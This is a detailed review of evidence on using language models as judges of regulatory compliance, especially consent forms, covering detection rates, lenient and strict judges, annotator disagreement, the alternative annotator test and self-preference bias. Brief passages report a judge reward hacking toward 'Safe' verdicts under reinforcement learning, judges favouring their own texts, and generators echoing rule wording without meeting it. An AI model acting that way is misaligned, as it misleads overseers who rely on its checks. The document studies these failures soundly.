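A programmer could substitute a threshold, such as every side effect that at least 1% of earlier participants had, but that would be a different rule. It would require the form to mention mild headaches and allow it to omit liver failure that affected one participant in 500. An exception for serious harms would fix this case but raise new questions, such as what counts as serious and what to do about a drug that nobody has taken. Each answer would be a medical and legal judgement that FDA left to investigators and review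 boards. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their system, which can apply explicit rules but can't reason from precedents or expert judgement.

Code can still help if a physician first lists the serious risks, as supporters of the judge suggest, but it can't check whether that list is complete.

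## Does the judge catch violations?

A judge can agree with annotators on most checks because most texts comply and compliant text is easy to pass. GPT-5, for instance, matched the program's labels on 78% of the share narratives but caught only 14 of the 79 violations. All three views of the judge depend on how many violations it catches, but that number means little without the compliant pass rate, because a judge that flags everything catches every violation.

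### Fourteen judges that rarely objected

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured both rates on a task from programming classes. Fourteen language models commented on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Each model then judged whether the comments, including its own, were valid. Experts labelled the comments from six of the models and found 453 of 5,973 (7.6%) invalid. The invalid comments gave wrong advice or referred to code that wasn't in the student's program.

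Most of the judges passed more than 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most, 53.5%, but it also had the lowest pass rate for valid comments, 83.8%. In a batch of 1,000 comments with 75 invalid ones, those rates would give these results:

| Judge | Invalid comments caught (of 75) | Valid comments flagged (of 925) | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
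| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 92.5% |
| One model with rates of 25% and 96% | 19 | 37 | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 150 | 81.5% |
| Flag if at least 4 of the 14 models object | 23 | 42 | 90.7% |

The agreement rate puts the judge that catches nothing first and the one that catches the most last.

Combining the models did not help much. A majority vote caught 19.2% of invalid comments, and rejecting a comment whenever at least four models flagged it raised that to 30.9%. If each model had caught 25% independently of the others, a majority vote would have caught fewer than 4%. The models must therefore have caught and missed many of the same errors, which limits how much adding more models can help.

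These rates shouldn't be applied directly to consent forms. To judge a comment, a model has to work out what the student's program does and what the student meant it to do, which is much harder than looking for a duration in a form. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-4o did far better in InformGen's validation, where it caught at least 80% of violations in the procedures and risks sections. But the programming study shows that a judge's detection rate can be low even when agreement is above 90%.

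### Where a lenient judge and a human part ways

The model judge was also lenient in a check that closely resembles a regulatory one. *Coding-Free and Privacy-Preserving Agentic Framework for Data-Driven Clinical Research* (Kim, Park et al., 2026) presents CARIS, a system that plans a clinical study, trains a prediction model on patient data and writes the paper. CARIS wrote three papers using Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Sonnet and a human evaluator then checked each paper against 28 items based on TRIPOD+AI, a guideline on what papers about clinical prediction models should report. Claude gave the papers an average of 96%, and the human gave them 82%.

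They consistently disagreed on three items:

- **Novelty.** Claude often accepted a well-structured method as a sufficient contribution, while the human wanted clearer originality.
- **Code availability.** Claude accepted "available upon request", while the human required a public repository.
- **Figures.** Claude often overlooked missing references to figures and inaccurate descriptions of them.

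Rewriting the item about code to require a public repository would probably settle the disagreement over it. Checking the figures requires a judge that can compare the text with the images. Judging novelty requires knowledge of the field, so an expert should probably do it.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The paper reports a kappa of 0.70 between Claude and the human, but if the two scores are shares of all 84 checks, the human marked about 15 items as failed and Claude about three, which would cap kappa at about 0.3. The scores may instead be averages over the checklist's nine sections, which would give more weight to items in short sections. Either way, one evaluator and three papers are too few to give a precise detection rate.

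### Some judges are lenient and others strict

In the EU AI Act benchmark, five of the ten models were lenient on average and five were strict, even though they judged the same documents. Marino and colleagues wrote their instructions to discourage models from agreeing too readily, but o3 mini still rated 54.2% of the excerpts higher than the median legal annotator did and only 1.7% lower.

The last column of this table, calculated from the published averages, shows how much of each model's total distance from the annotators came from ratings that were too high.

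| Judge | Average difference from the annotators' median | Share of the distance from overrating |
|---|---|---|
| o3 mini | +0.74 points | 98% |
| GPT-4o | +0.46 | 91% |
| Grok 4 | +0.24 | 75% |
| GPT-5 | −0.07 | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.15 | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.23 | 25% |

GPT-4o rated most of the excerpts too generously and very few too harshly, but it could still tell better documentation from worse. The correlation between its ranking and the annotators' was 0.84, about the same as GPT-5's.

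This kind of leniency is fairly easy to correct. A reviewer could move the cut-off and inspect everything that GPT-4o rates 3 or lower, instead of 2 or lower. Changing the tone of the instructions worked less well. When the team asked GPT-4o to be "harsh" and "critical", its ratings became less inflated, but the ranking, the weighted kappa and the average distance from the annotators all got worse. Li and colleagues describe a similar case in medical education, where an examiner model marked leniently until it was told to be stricter. However, a judge can lower its ratings without getting better at finding faults.

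### A judge trained to find violations

A model trained for the task might do better than a general one. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of judges for AI-written medical answers. MedGuard takes an answer, its context and the applicable criteria, and returns "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a reason. It assesses medical safety, compliance and ethics separately.

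An answer fails on compliance if it conflicts with laws and regulations, professional requirements, an institution's procedures or a platform's policies. Examples include prescribing without authority, falsifying medical documents and running a trial that breaks the rules governing it. This definition of compliance is much broader than InformGen's.

MedGuard defines an answer as "Safe" only if the available information supports that verdict. If information is missing or contradictory and a serious concern remains, the answer is "Unsafe". Under this policy, a judge that checks consent forms without the protocol would have to flag every draft that doesn't mention follow-up (rule 1g). It would catch every such omission, but it would also flag every correct form for a trial with no follow-up.

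To test the judges, the MedGuard team built a benchmark of paired answers to the same question. One answer in each pair meets the requirements, and the other breaks one of them while leaving the rest intact. There are 1,904 compliance pairs, adapted from three existing datasets. HealthBench contains health conversations with a separate rubric for each case, MedSafetyBench tests medical safety, and MedHallTune contains questions about medical images. These are the F1 scores out of 100:

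| Judge | HealthBench | MedSafetyBench | MedHallTune |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGuard, 27 billion parameters | 92.6 | 97.4 | 99.5 |
| MedGuard, 4 billion parameters | 88.1 | 90.4 | 96.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.2 | 97.5 | 95.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.4 | 96.7 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, before MedGuard training | 84.5 | 90.6 | 96.9 |

The MedSafetyBench column is the least reliable for comparing models, because the team tested its own models and some of the others on different subsets.

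The paper doesn't report precision or recall for compliance, but its F1 scores imply a minimum for the share of violations caught. Half the answers in each set are violations, so to score 92.6 on HealthBench, the larger MedGuard model must have caught at least about 85% of the violations and passed at least about 85% of the compliant answers. The paper also reports how often Claude Fable 5 judged both answers in a pair correctly. It did so for 78.1% of pairs on HealthBench, 94.9% on MedSafetyBench and 91.6% on MedHallTune, so it must have caught at least those shares of the violations. A general model can therefore detect most violations when asked about a specific requirement.

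Label errors limit how much the highest scores mean. Language models helped check that each altered answer contained the intended violation. Licensed physicians then reviewed a random sample of 500 compliance examples and found 96.0% of the labels correct. If about 4% of the labels are wrong, a judge that scores 99.5 is probably matching some of the wrong ones, unless nearly all the errors are in the other two datasets.

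Scores were much lower where the judge needed detailed medical knowledge. The larger MedGuard model scored 59.1 and Claude Fable 5 scored 57.2 on whether a drug interacts with one the patient already takes, where random guessing would score about 50. The text contains the prohibited combination, but the judge has to know that it's dangerous. This supports the sceptics' distinction between rules that name what to look for and rules such as 2a, on reasonably foreseeable risks.

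### When a judge flags too much

A judge that treats every doubt as a violation can have a high detection rate and still be useless. MedGuard also tested whether models could recognise when a patient's record lacked the information needed for a medical calculation, and whether they could detect false answers to medical questions. In both tests, half the cases were sound. The rates below are published or calculated from published figures.

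| Judge | Task | Violations caught | Sound cases passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Unsupported calculations | 99% | 21% |
| GLM-5.2 | False medical answers | 31% | 95% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | False medical answers | 81% | 23% |
| MedGuard's verification model, 27 billion parameters | False medical answers | 53% | 98% |

GLM-5.2, a large Chinese model, was extremely strict on one task and lenient on the other. A model's leniency can vary by task, so a sponsor can't assume that a judge strict about dosages will also be strict about consent forms.

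Baichuan-M2-32B, a medical model, caught 81% of the false answers largely because it flagged 557 of all 706 answers. It had search tools but never used them, and in at least one case it rejected a correct answer for lack of evidence, though it hadn't looked for any. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model did the same with a correct answer about nerve cells. MedGuard's verification model, trained to search before deciding, found the original study and accepted that answer.

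Searching almost eliminated the false flags, but the verification model still detected only 53% of the false answers. A sponsor that wants to screen out dangerous text might find that rate unacceptable. The model is still the better judge overall, with an agreement rate of 76% compared with 52% for Baichuan.

Training can also make a judge more lenient. In one experiment, the team trained a model with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, and the model began to favour "Safe" verdicts. The smallest model's scores fell by 16 and 27 points on two of the safety datasets. The team calls this reward hacking, meaning that the model earned rewards without learning the task. Anyone who trains a judge on labelled checks should therefore measure its detection rate again.

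### Why omissions are harder to find

When an answer contains a forbidden statement, a judge that reads every sentence will reach it and can compare it with the rule. In one example, which the MedGuard team chose to show a success, an answer about patient privacy advises delaying the report of a notifiable disease until the patient consents. The rest of the answer is about confidentiality and sounds responsible. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model passed the answer, while the trained one quoted the advice to wait and flagged it.

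When a text omits a required detail, no single sentence shows the violation. To conclude that a consent form doesn't say how long follow-up lasts, the judge has to read the whole form and rule out every passage that might say so. It can easily mistake a vague passage about follow-up for the missing detail.

MedGuard's training data marks an error by the number of the sentence that contains it. An omission has no such sentence, so the team marks the gap where the missing text belongs, such as "3.5" for a warning that should come between sentences 3 and 4. The published results for locating errors come from tests that require the judge to name a faulty sentence, so they don't show how well MedGuard locates omissions.

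Judges can find omissions when the checklist names the missing item. CARIS also writes applications to review boards, and experts revised three of them over three or four rounds. Claude Sonnet then checked the finished applications and reported that two still lacked statements on conflicts of interest or regulatory compliance. The experts had missed these gaps or left them in. Nobody measured how many other gaps Claude missed, but the example shows why a judge can be useful after human review as well as before it.

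As the sceptics point out, omissions are harder to catch when the rule doesn't name the missing item. For example, a consent form that lists nine of ten serious risks looks complete to a reader who doesn't know about the tenth.

### Testing a judge with planted violations

Real violations are often too rare for researchers to measure how reliably the judge catches them, particularly for a single rule. Researchers can instead plant violations in compliant texts. The correct verdict is then known in advance, provided the original text complied and the change broke the rule.

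For a consent form, the changes might look like this (the examples are invented):

| Change to a compliant form | Rule | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Add "By signing, you give up your right to sue" | No waiver of legal rights (section 50.20) | Not met |
| Delete the sentence on the length of follow-up | 1h | Not met |
| Replace "seven visits of about three hours each" with "regular visits" | 4c | Not met |
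| Delete one serious risk from a list of ten | 2a | Not met |
| Reword the sentence on duration without changing its meaning | 1h | Met |

The first change adds a forbidden statement, and the next three remove information. Reporting the detection rate for each change separately would show whether the judge finds omissions as reliably as forbidden statements. The last change only rewords the text, so it tests for false flags.

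Planting violations also makes it practical to test each rule separately. If a team deletes the length of follow-up from 50 forms and the judge catches 45 of the deletions, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 79% to 96%. InformGen's 100 validated trials may contain only a few real violations of the same rule.

The fairest way to score such a test is by pairs, counting a success only if the judge passes the original answer and flags the altered one. A judge that flags everything or passes everything then scores zero. On the HealthBench compliance pairs, HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model with 8 billion parameters, judged both answers correctly in only 19.3% of pairs, even though its F1 was 51.4.

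The severity of a planted error matters too. The MedGuard team tested its models on 1,405 pairs of medical reasoning, one version of which contained planted errors. These are the F1 scores, averaged over the "Safe" and "Unsafe" classes:

| Planted errors | Qwen3.5-27B | MedGuard, 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 77.5 | 85.4 |
| Critical | 68.7 | 83.5 |
| Final answer stays correct | 82.9 | 88.7 |
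| Final answer becomes wrong | 65.2 | 81.3 |

The untrained model did worse on critical errors than on major ones. It also did much worse when the errors led to a wrong answer. This may be because faulty reasoning contradicts a correct answer but is consistent with a matching wrong one, and so looks sound. Training reduced both gaps. For consent forms, this suggests planting errors that fit the rest of the document. For example, if a form omits both a risk and the test that monitors it, nothing else in the form would show that the risk is missing.

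Another result on altered text is harder to interpret. According to Li and colleagues, a study of chatbots that help choose an antidepressant used Claude Opus 4.6 to validate medical concepts. The model's kappa with human annotators was 0.78 for unaltered concepts but only 0.24 for altered ones. One would expect this drop from a judge that overlooks alterations, but kappa doesn't show which errors the model made. The share of violations may also have differed between the two sets, which alone would change kappa. The detection rate for the altered concepts would show how often the model missed them.

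Planted violations may be easier to spot than real ones, as Marino and colleagues found with their first prompts. They may also tend to appear in the same part of a text. When the MedGuard team audited 1,339 faulty texts from existing datasets, 82.3% of the errors were in the last third of the text. A judge trained or tested on such texts could score well by flagging passages near the end, so the team varied the positions of errors in its own training data.

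Tests that plant a violation in half the texts also make a judge's flags look more reliable than they would be in use. If a judge catches 93% of violations and passes 93% of compliant checks, 93% of its flags are correct on such a test, but only 21% would be correct if 2% of real checks involved a violation.

For rule 2a, planted violations also can't test whether the judge catches the omission of a risk that the whole team has overlooked, because a physician can only delete known risks from a form.

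## Are human annotations a sound standard?

Researchers know the correct label in advance when they insert a violation into a text themselves. They need human annotators to label ordinary drafts, and qualified annotators often disagree. A model judge's score on these drafts therefore depends partly on how researchers combine several opinions into one label.

### Turning several answers into one

The cheapest reference label is a single annotator's answer, which reflects that person's mistakes and habits. With several annotators, researchers can take the majority vote or, for ratings, the median or mean. They can also ask the annotators to discuss each case until they agree.

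The EU AI Act benchmark contains a case where this choice matters a great deal. On its five-point scale, three annotators rated a credit-scoring system's compliance with the article on risk management 1, 5 and 5, the widest split in the dataset. Suppose one judge rates the same excerpt 5 and another rates it 3:

| Reference label | Value | Error of the judge that answers 5 | Error of the judge that answers 3 |
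|---|---|---|---|
| The annotator who answered 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Either of the other annotators | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Median | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Mean | 3.7 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

Marino and colleagues used the median, which favours the first judge. The mean favours the second, even though no annotator gave a 3.

Discussion between annotators can correct oversights, because one can point out a sentence that another missed, but it can also hide how much they disagreed. In *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025), two people without medical training compared pairs of medical summaries and settled on a joint answer for each pair, so the answers don't show whether they agreed from the start.

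In a study by Chen and colleagues, four medical experts separately compared the same 246 pairs of summaries, choosing the better summary in each pair or calling a tie. All four gave the same answer for only 19.2% of the pairs. The paper also reports 54% agreement among groups of three. This probably means that three of the four experts agreed on 54% of the pairs, since the average across every possible trio couldn't exceed about 39% when all four agreed so rarely. Even if the 54% excludes the pairs on which all four agreed, about a quarter of the pairs had no answer that three experts shared.

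In one study in Li and colleagues' review, GPT-4, acting as the judge, matched at least one expert 83% of the time. When the experts disagree, at least two of the three possible answers match an expert, so a judge that answered at random would match at least one expert on at least 60% of the pairs.

### Why panels agree better than their members do

*Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* (Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) used models to break summaries of cancer research into separate facts. A panel of five models and a panel of human experts then judged whether the source supported each fact. Agreement (kappa) was 0.43 among the experts and 0.40 among the models, but 0.67 between the two panels.

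Models can agree with the experts more than the experts agree with each other even when models and people are equally accurate, so this pattern does not by itself show that the models understood the experts better. In an invented example, every model and every person is right on 80% of checks, half of the checks are violations, and all errors are independent.

| Comparison | Kappa in the invented example | Kappa in the oncology study |
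|---|---|---|
| One person with another | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| One model with another | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| One model with the majority of three people | 0.48 | – |
| Majority of five models with a panel of people | 0.70 | 0.67 |

Majority voting corrects many individual mistakes, so three people voting together are right on 90% of checks and five models on 94%. Because both panels are usually right, they usually agree. The panel of models is more accurate than one person, but a panel of five equally accurate people would do just as well. A single model also agrees more with the people's majority (0.48) than people agree with each other (0.36), although it is no more accurate than any of them.

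The figure of 0.67 also slightly overstates the models' agreement with the experts, because it comes from counting a fact as supported only if at least four of the five models accepted it, the cut-off that gave the highest agreement. Of the 532 facts that more than one expert reviewed, 455 had only two reviewers, so no majority could settle a disagreement.

Majority voting doesn't remove a mistake that most annotators share, and it can't create a standard when annotators hardly agree. Stenzl and colleagues also asked experts and models to rank three versions of a summary by relevance, two of which had deliberately been made worse. Weighted kappa was only 0.11 among the experts, 0.36 among the models and 0.16 between the two panels. The models' rankings were more consistent with one another than the experts' were, but they still matched the experts' rankings poorly.

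### Mistakes and open questions

Some disagreements are mistakes, while others arise because a rule allows more than one answer. InformGen's rule 2g, for example, requires a statement that the treatment may involve currently unforeseeable risks, but only "when appropriate".

Suppose a trial gives an approved arthritis drug, at its usual dose, to people with a rare cancer. The draft lists the drug's known side effects but doesn't say there may be others. One annotator answers "not met" because nobody has tested the drug in people with this cancer, and it could harm them in unexpected ways. Another answers "met" because doctors have prescribed the drug for years and know its risks well, so the draft doesn't need to say this. Both answers are defensible unless the review board has decided the point. Whichever answer the judge gives, one of the two annotators would mark it as an error.

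If the draft does contain the sentence "This drug may have risks that we do not know about yet", but an annotator overlooks it and answers "not met", rereading the draft would correct that answer. Rereading wouldn't settle the disagreement about the first draft.

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* identifies two reasons why an instruction may have no single correct answer. It can be ambiguous because it lacks context the reader needs, or vague because it uses a poorly defined concept. For consent forms, a sponsor can resolve much of the ambiguity in "when appropriate" by giving annotators and the judge the board's decision. But "reasonably foreseeable" is vague, so more context helps only if someone also defines what counts.

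Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, show how such rules can distort a judge's score. They distinguish the answer an annotator gives from the set of answers that the annotator considers reasonable. Suppose ten people assess the arthritis draft. Two accept only "met", two accept only "not met", and six would accept either. If the form makes them choose one, the label depends on how those six resolve their doubt:

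| | The six choose "met" | The six choose "not met" |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for "met" | 8 | 2 |
| Votes for "not met" | 2 | 8 |
| Majority label | met | not met |

When it is unclear whether a draft complies, human annotators might label it compliant while the judge labels it noncompliant. The judge would then score badly even if its interpretation of the rule matched theirs exactly. Researchers can't detect this from the forced choices alone.

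Researchers can avoid the problem by asking annotators to mark every answer they consider reasonable, or by adding an option for "either answer is reasonable". InformGen's "Partial Yes" means that a draft meets part of the rule, so it doesn't cover the arthritis draft, where annotators are unsure whether the rule applies at all.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how ambiguous annotations affect the choice of a judge, using five commercial models that judged whether online comments were toxic. The existing human annotations combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" in one answer, so the team tried different assumptions about how many of the people who gave it would also have accepted "toxic". If none would have, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the same decision as people about whether to block a comment 61% of the time, and Mistral Small 6%. If 30% would have, the figures were 55% and 84%. Choosing a judge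 by its agreement with the majority label selected Claude in both cases. The best judge therefore depended on how many people would also have accepted "toxic", which the annotations didn't record.

The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, extends the work to 11 rating tasks and nine models. Judges selected using forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than those selected using ratings that allowed more than one answer.

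In the team's simulations, careless errors in even 30% of annotators' ratings usually had less effect than forced choices on which judge came out best, because errors in the human labels affect every judge's score. But the errors did distort estimates of how common a property was. For consent forms, this suggests that careless annotators are a bigger problem for measuring a generator's compliance rate than for choosing between two judges.

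Annotators can also disagree because some are stricter overall than others. In the EU AI Act benchmark, one of the six annotators rated documents low by an average of 0.92 points, and another rated them high by an average of 0.60. Without these two, Krippendorff's alpha would have risen from 0.651 to 0.786. Marino and colleagues kept both annotators' ratings to avoid excluding people after seeing the results. If the team had used only one of these two annotators, a judge's apparent leniency would have depended heavily on which one they chose.

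### The alternative annotator test, step by step

Since people disagree, a fairer question than whether the judge matches the label is whether it matches the group as well as a member of the group does. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* turns this into a procedure:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each check, count how many of the remaining annotators the judge matches, and how many the left-out annotator matches.
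3. Calculate the share of checks on which the judge does at least as well as the left-out annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance for the judge's lower cost. The paper uses an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
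5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items. A smaller invented example shows how the counting works when annotator A is left out:

| Check | A | B | C | Judge | Closer to B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | met | met | met | met | tie |
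| 2 | not met | met | met | met | judge |
| 3 | met | met | not met | not met | tie |
| 4 | not met | not met | not met | met | A |
| 5 | met | not met | not met | not met | judge |

The judge does at least as well as A on four of the five checks (80%), and A does at least as well as the judge on three (60%). An allowance of 0.2 lowers the rate the judge has to beat from 60% to 40%. Its 80% is well above that, but five checks are far too few for a significant result.

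Check 3 is a tie because B and C disagree, so any answer matches exactly one of them. With three annotators and yes-or-no answers, a check can't favour either side when the other two annotators disagree. This is reasonable for rules that are open to interpretation, but it means a pass is little evidence of how the judge handles those rules.

The paper cautions that a judge is less likely to pass when annotators disagree a lot, because the comparison becomes noisy. With yes-or-no answers and the 0.2 allowance for experts, however, disagreement can make a pass more likely. If three annotators and the judge all answered 100 checks by tossing coins, the expected difference between the judge and each annotator would be zero, with a standard error of about 0.05. This is far enough below 0.2 that the judge would pass almost every time. A pass therefore has to come with evidence that the annotators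 agree well beyond chance.

The paper also proves that the best possible judge under this test always predicts the annotators' majority vote. If most annotators misread a rule, a judge that reads it correctly will score lower than one that misreads it the same way.

Marino and colleagues ran the test on 60 excerpts with three annotators, which gives a fairer comparison than their main agreement figures.

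| Judge | Annotators it won against | At least as good as the left-out annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 3 | 91% of the time |
| GPT-5 | 2 of 3 | 85% |
| Grok 4 | 2 of 3 | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 0 of 3 | 79% |

The other six models didn't win against any annotator either. So three models could have replaced one of these annotators, but GPT-4o, which InformGen uses, could not. Its 79% sounds high only because it includes ties.

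A model can pass the test on a whole dataset but fail on parts of it. When the test's developers applied it to images of skin lesions, the models passed on colour features but did poorly on shape features, such as whether a lesion had an irregular border.

*AltRA-Test* also suits designs like the oncology study, where up to three reviewers from a pool of five checked each fact. It was correct more often than existing methods in simulations where the researchers knew whether the model was better or worse than the human annotators.

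### Who the annotators are

Agreement with annotators is less informative when they know less about what the rule covers. Any careful reader can apply rule 1h, on duration, but rule 2a, on foreseeable risks, requires a clinician who knows the drug and similar ones. A lawyer is better placed to decide whether a sentence appears to waive a participant's rights, and a review board member is better placed to decide when an additional element is appropriate. Annotators drawn from only one of these professions could agree closely and still be wrong about the rules outside their field.

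InformGen's preprint refers to "human experts" without describing their training, how the team combined their answers, or whether more than one person did each compliance check. Wang and colleagues counted GPT-4o as wrong wherever it differed from the human answers. If the annotators had little experience with FDA rules, some of GPT-4o's apparent false flags could be violations they missed, and the finding that GPT-4o was "more stringent" could mean that they were lenient.

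Specialists are hard to recruit. Marino and colleagues found very few people who knew the EU AI Act and would do long annotation work, so they accepted people with more general legal training, including students. They gave everyone a training session on the Act, and a law graduate on the team checked the labels' quality. They also published the annotators' written reasons so that a specialist could later reconsider a disputed label. A study of consent forms could do the same and reserve its limited specialist time for the rules that need it.

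### Can a second model replace the person?

If specialists are scarce, researchers may check one model judge against another. *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (Rieff, Staab and colleagues, 2026) provides data for comparing that check with a physician's assessment. The paper studies how watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that identify text as machine-written, affect the quality of medical answers. Gemini 3 Flash was the judge. A board-certified physician and a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, assessed the same 650 samples, 150 of which were pairs of answers.

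| What they assessed | Judge with physician | Judge with second model |
|---|---|---|
| Invented medical terms | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Real terms used wrongly | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Different diagnostic reasoning in two answers | 0.65 | 0.66 |

These are kappa values, weighted in the last row. Comparing the judge with the second model would have shown fairly accurately where the judge was reliable. It would also have made the judge look slightly better than comparing it with the physician did, particularly on misused terms, where medical knowledge matters most.

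Rieff and colleagues conclude that two independently trained models recovered the same signal. That is plausible for invented terms, where the physician also agreed. But two models can also agree because they make the same mistakes, and we can't tell which happened from their agreement alone.

In the EU AI Act benchmark, GPT-4o's weighted kappa was 0.92 with Grok 3 mini and 0.87 with o3 mini, but only 0.775 with the human median. All three models rated documents too generously on average. A team that validated GPT-4o against either of the other models would have found excellent agreement and missed their shared leniency. Disagreement between models is more useful, because at least one of them must be wrong if the rule has a single answer. A second model can therefore help choose which checks people should label, but it can't replace their labels.

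### Can a model write the criteria?

People also write the criteria that a judge applies, but a model could do this too. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, using software that turns recorded medical appointments into notes. For each of 823 cases, two clinicians independently wrote weighted lists of what a good note should contain, and OpenAI's o3 wrote a third. A language model then scored ten notes per case against each list. The team used Kendall's tau to measure how similarly two lists ranked the notes. A tau of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

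| Version of the software | Two clinicians' lists | A clinician's list and the model's |
|---|---|---|
| First four versions | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.44 |
| Last three versions | 0.38 to 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

By the end, the model's lists agreed with the clinicians' lists at least as well as those lists agreed with each other. Each of the model's lists cost about $0.02, compared with $29.50 for a clinician's.

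About two thirds of this convergence came from a drop in agreement between the clinicians' lists. The software's median score had risen from about 84% to 95%, and good notes are hard to rank. Shah and colleagues attribute the remainder to better lists from o3, but it wrote only one list per case, so its lists were apparently the same for every version of the software. The remainder more likely reflects changes in the notes.

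The team also filtered the clinicians' lists, accepting a list only if the scoring model, using it, consistently ranked the note that the clinician considered best above the one they considered worst. Of 5,797 lists, 3,060 passed. The comparison therefore leaves out clinical judgements that the scoring model couldn't apply, and these may also be the hardest for a model to write down. Canvas Medical, the company that makes the software, funded the study.

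Shah and colleagues caution that agreement on rankings isn't clinical equivalence, since two checklists can produce the same order while emphasising different things. This matters even more for regulatory checks, which need a verdict on each requirement instead of a ranking. Suppose a model turns FDA's guidance into a checklist but leaves out the duty to describe foreseeable risks. The checklist could still rank ten drafts sensibly, because careful drafts tend to be better in many ways at once, but it could also pass a draft that omits a serious risk. A lawyer or board member can check the list against the regulation with little work, because they only have to do it once for each rule set.

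## Is the verdict swayed by anything other than the rule?

Even with qualified annotators and a sound checklist, a judge may respond to features unrelated to compliance, such as which model wrote the draft, how the rule is phrased or how long the text is. Researchers test for this by changing one such feature and counting how many verdicts change. They also alter the text or the rule so that every verdict should change, and check whether it does. Average agreement with annotators can hide these biases, and a bias that affects two generators unequally can rank the worse one higher.

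### When the judge wrote the draft

GPT-4o wrote half of the drafts in InformGen's main evaluation and judged all of them, so self-preference may have biased its verdicts. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own texts, or those of related models, more than their quality justifies.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measures self-preference in yes-or-no checks of the kind InformGen uses. For each judge, the paper divides the share of violations wrongly passed in the judge's own texts by the average share that judge wrongly passed in texts from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and 1.5 means the judge is 50% more likely to pass a violation if it wrote the text. General leniency raises both shares, so it has little effect on the ratio.

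They tested 12 judges on three sets of tasks. In IFEval, a program can verify each instruction, such as "no commas". In LiveCodeBench, code either passes a test or fails it. HealthBench has no such ground truth, so the team used the majority vote of five models as the reference label. These are the ratios for five of the judges:

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
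| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

Precise rules don't prevent self-preference, but its size varies widely. GPT-5's ratio of 20 is high, but it compares fairly rare errors, since 97% of GPT-5's verdicts about code were correct. Its ratio on IFEval is too uncertain to establish any bias (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 2.53). On HealthBench, self-preference moved models' overall scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 gave itself about 4 points more than a panel of judges did.

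The ratio doesn't show why a judge passes its own errors. Pombal and colleagues found a link between this tendency and a model's ability to recognise its own text. But a model that misinterprets a problem when writing code may also misinterpret it when judging that code, which would raise the ratio without any favouritism.

Self-preference can't explain InformGen's lead, because Wang and colleagues compared InformGen and the baseline using the same underlying models. It would more likely shrink the lead. Suppose InformGen's drafts truly meet 98% of the rules, the baseline's meet 70%, and the judge never flags a rule that was met. If the judge passes 10% of violations, the scores are 98.2% and 73.0%. If self-preference raises that share to 15.4%, the scores become 98.3% and 74.6%. The baseline gains more because it has more violations to overlook.

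Self-preference would matter if a sponsor used GPT-4o to compare GPT-4o's drafts with those of another developer's model. The simplest remedy is to use a judge unrelated to either model. Checking all the rules in one request also reduced self-preference slightly in the IFEval tests, but it brings back the halo effects that separate checks are meant to avoid.

### When the generator knows the criteria

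InformGen has another advantage over its baseline, unrelated to which model wrote the text. Wang and colleagues attribute its high compliance to "explicit regulatory guidance and site-specific policies", while the baseline received only general advice on drafting each section. If InformGen drafts from the rules that the judge later applies, its high score partly reflects how well a model can follow instructions it was given.

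It isn't clear how much of the rule table InformGen receives. According to the caption of the system's diagram, the FDA's rules are used for evaluation and the site's template for drafting. But a hospital's template presumably covers most of what the FDA requires, so even a generator given only the template would have much of what the judge checks for.

A drafting tool should know the rules, which are public and which a human writer would have at hand. The comparison is a fair test of which system produces more compliant drafts, but it is weaker evidence of why. To find out whether InformGen's retrieval and extracted tables improve compliance, the team would have to give the baseline the same rules and measure how much of the gap remains. If most of it disappeared, a sponsor could get nearly the same compliance by adding the rules to the baseline's prompt.

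The more serious risk is that a generator learns to repeat the rule instead of satisfying it. Rule 2c says that participants should, where relevant, hear about possible disclosures of private information, the measures that protect their data and the limits of those measures. An invented draft might read:

> Your private information could be disclosed unintentionally. Measures are in place to protect your privacy and data, but they have limits.

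This text contains nearly all the rule's words, so a judge that relies on matching words would pass it, even though it contains no explanation of any measure or limit.

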